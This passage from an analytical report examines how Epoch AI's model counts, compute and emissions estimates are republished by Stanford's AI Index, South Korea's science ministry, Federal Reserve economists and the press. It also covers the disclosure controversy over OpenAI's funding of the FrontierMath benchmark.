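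The United States has about 1.7 times as many models as China in both snapshots. That ratio is more reliable than either count, at least as a description of Epoch's list.

### South Korea's missing models

South Korea's government wants the country to become one of the world's top three in AI, and its science ministry follows the AI Index closely. The dispute began with the 2024 edition, according to a history by Jang Yu-mi of the technology news site ZDNet Korea, 장 (2026), *"韓 모델 또 누락"…'AI 3강' 노린 정부, 스탠포드 지표 정조준*. Stanford HAI had counted 109 foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks) for the United States, 20 for China, eight for the United Kingdom, four for the United Arab Emirates and none for South Korea. The ministry protested through the South Korean consulate in San Francisco and named five companies with their own models, including Naver,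 LG and Samsung.

The zero in 2024 counts foundation models and the later figures count notable models, so they don't form a single series. But Epoch's list may well have had the same gap in South Korean models. When Epoch added EXAONE 3.5, LG AI Research's *LG's EXAONE 3.5 listed in "Notable AI Models"* (2025) advertised it as the only Korean model listed in two years. EXAONE 3.5 was also the only South Korean model in the 2025 edition of the AI Index.

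The 2026 edition had five. On April 14, the day after its release, the ministry announced that South Korea had risen from fourth place to third (DigitalToday, 2026). Its fourth place the year before was based on a single model, and three other countries also had one.

Nine days later the ministry said that the report contained omissions and that Stanford HAI, after the ministry's request for further checks, would raise the count to eight. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026), the eight were four models from LG AI Research and one each from Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom and NC AI. Only LG and Naver had appeared in the original list, according to a ZDNet Korea headline from the same day, so the additions were the models from Upstage, SK Telecom and NC AI. With them, the list included all five teams in the government's project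 to develop homegrown foundation models. DigitalToday (2026) reported that the ministry took the correction as a sign that the world was recognising South Korean AI.

According to 장, Stanford HAI made the correction after both the ministry and ZDNet Korea had asked it to check. It did so by replacing its February copy of Epoch's database with one from April 22, the day before the ministry's announcement, so the American and Chinese counts changed too. Epoch must have had the three added models on its notable list by then. It isn't clear whether Epoch added them because of the request or in a routine update.

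Stanford HAI published the new figures in a revised report. A footnote gives the new snapshot date, but neither the introduction nor the section on notable models mentions a correction. Stanford HAI also quietly changed an estimate of GPT-4o's water use. The original chapter said that running GPT-4o for a year might use more water than 12 million people need for drinking, and the revised report says 1.2 million.

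On May 29, *한국 AI 산업의 위상과 도약 과제* (권, 2026), a study of South Korea's position based on the AI Index and published by the steelmaker POSCO's research institute, still used the old count of five. The revised figures were out by June 8, when a Taiwanese news report, *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型* (吳, 2026), gave 59, 35 and eight. More than five months later, EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* (2026) again reported five. The error did not affect South Korea's rank, because no country below it had more than one model in either version.

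### A listing as a national score

A high training cost alone can qualify a model for Epoch's list of notable models. LG AI Research, however, described the list as a set of models that had been "rigorously evaluated" and that researchers considered outstanding.

The ministry went further and treated listings as evidence about the whole country. On August 11, 2026, it announced that Epoch had listed new models from all four teams then in the state project, and that only the United States, China and South Korea had produced notable models so far that year. It said this showed that South Korea had world-class AI (김, 2026, *독파모 4개 팀 모두 해냈다…美 에포크AI '주목할 모델' 선정*). The claim about three countries relied on a list that was still incomplete. In the revised AI Index, five other places had one notable model each for 2025, and a country that produces one a year can easily be missing from the list in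 August.

Two days later the law firm Shin & Kim told clients that Epoch's list was one of the leading measures of how competitive countries and companies are in AI. The firm suggested in *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) that the listings could raise foreign confidence in South Korean AI and lead to joint research and new business abroad.

On August 18 the ministry dropped the startup Motif Technologies from the project and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). Epoch had listed a model from each of the four teams, so the ministry could not have relied on Epoch's list to decide which one to drop.

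Sha Sajadieh, who leads the AI Index, was more cautious about national comparisons in an interview with ZDNet Korea that September (김, 2026, *스탠퍼드 AI인덱스 총괄 "한국, AI 3강 가려면 특화모델 더 내놔야"*). Sajadieh said the AI Index alone couldn't establish how competitive South Korea was, because it doesn't combine its measures into an overall ranking and a country's position depends on the measure chosen. Taking several measures together, Sajadieh placed South Korea in the leading group, but said its Korean-language models had not yet reached the top of the international benchmarks the AI Index follows.

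By then the government had decided to act before errors appeared instead of asking for corrections afterwards. A new state AI policy centre, which opened on June 30, will collect data on South Korean models and supply it to the organisations behind international indexes, 장 reports. The data could help researchers abroad, who can easily miss some models because South Korean developers range from telecoms companies to game studios and differ in what they publish about their models. It would make South Korea's count more accurate, but it could also make comparisons less fair to countries that don't send any data.

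## Governments, think tanks and the press, 2025 and 2026

South Korea's ministry treated Epoch's list as a score. Officials and analysts elsewhere more often use Epoch's figures to support arguments about other subjects, such as economic competition or the cost of running AI. Their documents usually include a caveat, but often not in the sentence that others will quote.

### Three notes from the Federal Reserve

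The US Federal Reserve published at least three notes that use Epoch's data between October 2025 and July 2026. The earliest, *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), compares the United States with China and other advanced economies. It gives the United States an estimated 74% of "global high-end AI compute", China 14% and the European Union 4.8%. These shares come from Epoch's dataset of GPU clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that work together. They support Haag's conclusion that American strengths in computing and investment are durable. The note appeared in a series where staff give their own views, not the Federal Reserve's official position.

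According to a note under Haag's chart, the data cover only 10% to 20% of existing global capacity, so the 74% is the American share of the clusters Epoch had found. The American share of the rest is unknown, and the missing clusters are unlikely to be a random sample. Haag writes in an appendix that China keeps its computing capacity largely hidden, stopped reporting its supercomputers to international rankings around 2023 and gets some of its chips through smuggling. The appendix also describes indicators of China's high-end compute as "unreliable", but the only warning in the main text is the word "estimated".

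Haag's broader conclusion doesn't depend on the exact share, because the United States also leads China on other measures in the same article, though by very different margins.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed servers | 33.4 million | 21.2 million | 1.6 |
| Cloud service capacity (index) | 100 | 35.1 | 2.8 |
| AI supercomputer capacity in Epoch's data | 74% | 14% | 5.3 |
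| Planned data centre investment, 2024 to 2026 | 5,796 MW | 504 MW | 11.5 |

These measure different things, and most servers don't run AI. A reader can still be fairly confident that the United States leads, but much less confident that it leads by five to one.

The data and the expert opinion Haag cites also aren't fully independent of each other. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote Epoch's 2022 study of compute trends, helped compile the cluster data. Haag also cites Heim's work at RAND, a think tank, for the argument that China's strong models are weak evidence about the rest of its AI industry.

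Economists were more careful in a Federal Reserve (2026) note from February 13. They used Epoch's data to show planned computing capacity through 2030, and attributed the expected acceleration to "one estimate from Epoch AI". They also repeated the 10% to 20% limit below the published data. In those data, American capacity grows from about 1,150 quintillion operations per second in June 2025 to about 40,900 quintillion at the end of 2030, roughly 36-fold. Some of this growth may be an artefact, because companies like to announce new sites and Epoch may therefore know about a larger share of planned capacity than of existing capacity. Some planned sites may also never open.

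The third note, which the Federal Reserve (2026) published in July, uses Epoch's data on chip prices. It charts the falling cost of leading GPUs per unit of computing speed and of memory bandwidth, as evidence that running AI models has become cheaper. Epoch has to estimate less here because manufacturers publish their chips' specifications. The inference from chip prices to the cost of running a model is weaker, and the economists point out that GPUs are only one input and memory is another.

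### Briefings, consultations and think tanks

Epoch also advises governments directly. In its report on 2025, it lists paid consultations with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and with the EU AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the compute threshold. It also gave unpaid briefings to members of Congress at an Aspen Institute conference, to Capitol Hill staff and to the British government's AI directorate, and took part in the first meeting of Britain's AI Energy Council. Epoch doesn't say in the report what it told any of them, so these contacts are good evidence of access but only weak evidence of influence.

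Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a think tank, told Epoch that a report on Germany's AI compute strategy "relied heavily" on Epoch's GPU cluster database, which Haag also used, to compare Germany with other countries. He said the report informed conversations with senior German policymakers. The comparison could be unfair to Germany if Epoch finds German clusters less reliably than American ones.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the recent rate of software progress. The index combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of ability. Lifland's estimate became an input to a new forecasting model, so any error in the index could carry over into the forecast.

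Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI reported that people in Washington's federal policy circles trust Epoch because they don't suspect it of "motivated reasoning". Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress said Epoch was probably the organisation Burga cited most. Epoch collected these comments in its own survey and chose which to print. They are good evidence that particular people use its work, but they don't show how many people do or how carefully they use it.

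### Two estimates for Grok 4

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 emitted about 150,000 tons of CO₂ equivalent. Stanford HAI put the emissions at 72,816 tons in its 2026 AI Index. Both figures almost certainly start from Epoch's rough estimate of 246 million hours on H100 chips.

Stanford HAI doesn't print the full calculation, but its appendix describes the method. Staff used a public emissions calculator and took the chip-hours from Epoch's data or from developers' papers. For newer chips such as the H100, they substituted the older A100. That version of the A100 has a rated power of 400 watts, and

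246 million hours × 0.4 kW × 0.74 kg of CO₂ per kWh = 72,816 tons

exactly. The 0.74 is an inference, since the appendix doesn't list the carbon intensity that staff used for each model. But the same values also give exactly 59,200 tons, the AI Index's figure for Grok 3, if its training took 200 million hours. It would be an odd coincidence if Stanford had calculated them some other way.

Epoch started with the H100's maximum power of 700 watts. It multiplied this by 2.03 for other hardware such as network switches, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because average power during training is lower than the peak. The result is about 1.28 kilowatts per chip, more than three times Stanford's figure. For carbon intensity, Epoch used an average for natural gas, because gas turbines appear to have supplied most of the power for xAI's data centre in Memphis.

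| Step | Epoch AI | Stanford HAI (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 246 million | 246 million |
| Power per chip | 1.28 kW | 0.4 kW |
| Electricity | about 310 GWh | 98 GWh |
| CO₂ equivalent per kWh | 0.49 kg | 0.74 kg |
| Emissions | 154,000 tons | 72,816 tons |

The twofold gap understates the disagreement, because Stanford's lower electricity use and higher carbon intensity partly cancel out. Combining Stanford's electricity use with Epoch's carbon intensity gives about 48,000 tons, while the reverse combination gives about 233,000. This nearly fivefold range doesn't include any uncertainty about the chip-hours.

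Epoch's electricity estimate is the more believable of the two because an H100 uses more power than an A100, and a data centre also has to run and cool a lot of other equipment. It is harder to say who is closer on carbon intensity. Small mobile turbines are usually less efficient than the large gas plants that make up most of the average, so 0.49 may be too low. Epoch also calculated the training cost in two ways and got $490 million both times, but both calculations start from the same chip-hours.

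### From the AI Index to the news

Stanford's figure for Grok 4's emissions spread further with each new comparison. In the chapter, Stanford HAI wrote only that the emissions exceeded the lifetime emissions of an average car, which it gives as 63 tons, though its figure for Grok 4 is more than a thousand times that amount. *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a Stanford HAI summary for general readers, compared the emissions to driving 17,000 cars for a year. Quartz compared them to the lifetime emissions of roughly 1,000 cars.

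Stanford HAI and Quartz both kept the word "estimated" when they reported Grok 4's training emissions. AlgeriaTech, a smaller news site, dropped it from its article's summary and wrote that training Grok 4 "alone emitted 72,816 tons of CO2", although the article also mentions Epoch's figure of 154,000 tons. In the same summary, AlgeriaTech repeated the estimate of GPT-4o's water use that Stanford later cut to a tenth, and advised companies to add carbon and water measures to the scorecards they use to choose AI suppliers.

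The previous edition of the AI Index had led to similar coverage. Outlook Business's *Training Latest AI Models Emits 250x More Carbon Than an Average American* reported that training GPT-4 had emitted about 5,184 tons of carbon. That calculation also had to rely on outside estimates of the model's hardware and training time.

These cases support the criticism that people quote uncertain estimates as established facts, except that most writers do call the figures estimates. They leave out how large the uncertainty is, and a five-digit number makes it look small. "Somewhere between 50,000 and 250,000 tons" would have better described what anyone outside xAI knew, and even that range assumes the chip-hours are correct. Epoch is partly responsible because its own warning comes so late on the page, and Stanford added false precision by not rounding.

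### How much energy a ChatGPT query uses

Epoch has also corrected a widely repeated estimate of ChatGPT's electricity use. For years, journalists wrote that a query used about 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. That number came from multiplying Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search by ten, not from measuring ChatGPT. The factor of ten came from a remark by Alphabet's chairman that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a search.

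In February 2025, Josh You of Epoch estimated that a typical query to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, used about 0.3 watt-hours. He assumed that the model used 100 billion parameters for each token and wrote a 500-token answer. At two operations per parameter for each token, the answer takes 10¹⁴ operations, which an H100 chip running at a tenth of its top speed performs in about a second. The chip and its share of the other equipment would draw roughly 1,050 watts, or 0.29 watt-hours over that second.

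OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size or the typical length of an answer, so Epoch guessed both. Figures that companies published later were close to Epoch's result. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. Two months later, Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini app, including the energy used by idle machines and cooling.

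Altman's and Google's figures are decent evidence that Epoch had the right order of magnitude and that the older figure was too high, but they don't confirm Epoch's estimate precisely. Altman didn't explain what counted as a query or how OpenAI had measured it. Google's figure is for a different model, and because it is a median, it doesn't reflect the effect of a few very demanding requests.

The estimate also applies only to short answers from an ordinary chat model. For prompts with about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the 2026 AI Index includes estimates by Jegham and colleagues of 1.45 to 2.46 watt-hours for different versions of GPT-4o. Doubling Epoch's estimate to allow for the longer answer gives only about 0.6 watt-hours, so the estimates still differ by a factor of two and a half to four. For GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, Jegham and colleagues estimated 21.9 watt-hours,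 more than 70 times Epoch's figure for a typical GPT-4o query. A writer who quotes 0.3 watt-hours for AI queries in general would now understate their energy use, the reverse of the earlier mistake.

### FrontierMath and Epoch's clients

Epoch's figures are useful to governments partly because Epoch isn't an AI company. But some AI companies are its clients, and it didn't disclose one of these relationships in time.

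In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch acknowledged the funding on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

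Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted in January 2025 that this had been a mistake. The contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3, and he wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a test score is hard to trust when the company being tested has seen the answers, and readers in November had no way of knowing about this problem.

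Epoch later behaved more independently. In April 2025 it tested the public version of o3 and published a score of about 10%, well below OpenAI's 25%. The released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, which probably explains much of the difference. Epoch has openly stated that OpenAI also commissioned FrontierMath Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems, and it kept 20 of them in a private holdout set.

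Epoch responded more broadly by publishing a page that lists its funders, clients, collaborations and conflicts of interest. It had 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025, and it named most of the clients in its impact report.

| Client | Work in 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| Google DeepMind | The report *AI in 2030*; a joint paper on comparing benchmark scores; a test of Gemini Deep Think's mathematics |
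| xAI | A test of Grok 4's mathematics |
| EPRI, an energy research nonprofit | A report on the power needed for AI training |
| Stanford's AI Index; ARIA, a British research funding agency | Data Insights |
| UK AI Security Institute, EU AI Office, Sequoia Capital, Bridgewater Associates | Consultations |

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch, deserves the most scrutiny. Epoch examined possible limits on power, data and computing and found that developers would probably overcome all of them. That conclusion is convenient for a company spending heavily on AI, but Epoch had reached a similar one in its own 2024 study.

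The AI Index's commission is a smaller concern, because Stanford gains little from a higher or lower estimate for any one model. But Stanford is both Epoch's most prominent republisher and a customer, so Stanford's heavy use of the data is not an independent check on the data's quality.

Nothing suggests that clients have influenced the compute and energy estimates. Epoch put Grok 4's emissions at twice Stanford's figure, even though xAI had paid Epoch for work on the same model. A more realistic worry is that Epoch needs the goodwill of companies whose secret figures it tries to estimate, and publishing a list of clients doesn't remove that need.

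Press coverage can also omit the disclosure. On its page for journalists, Epoch AI names OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its collaborators, but the ready-made paragraph it offers for use in print calls Epoch "an independent research nonprofit" and mentions neither company.
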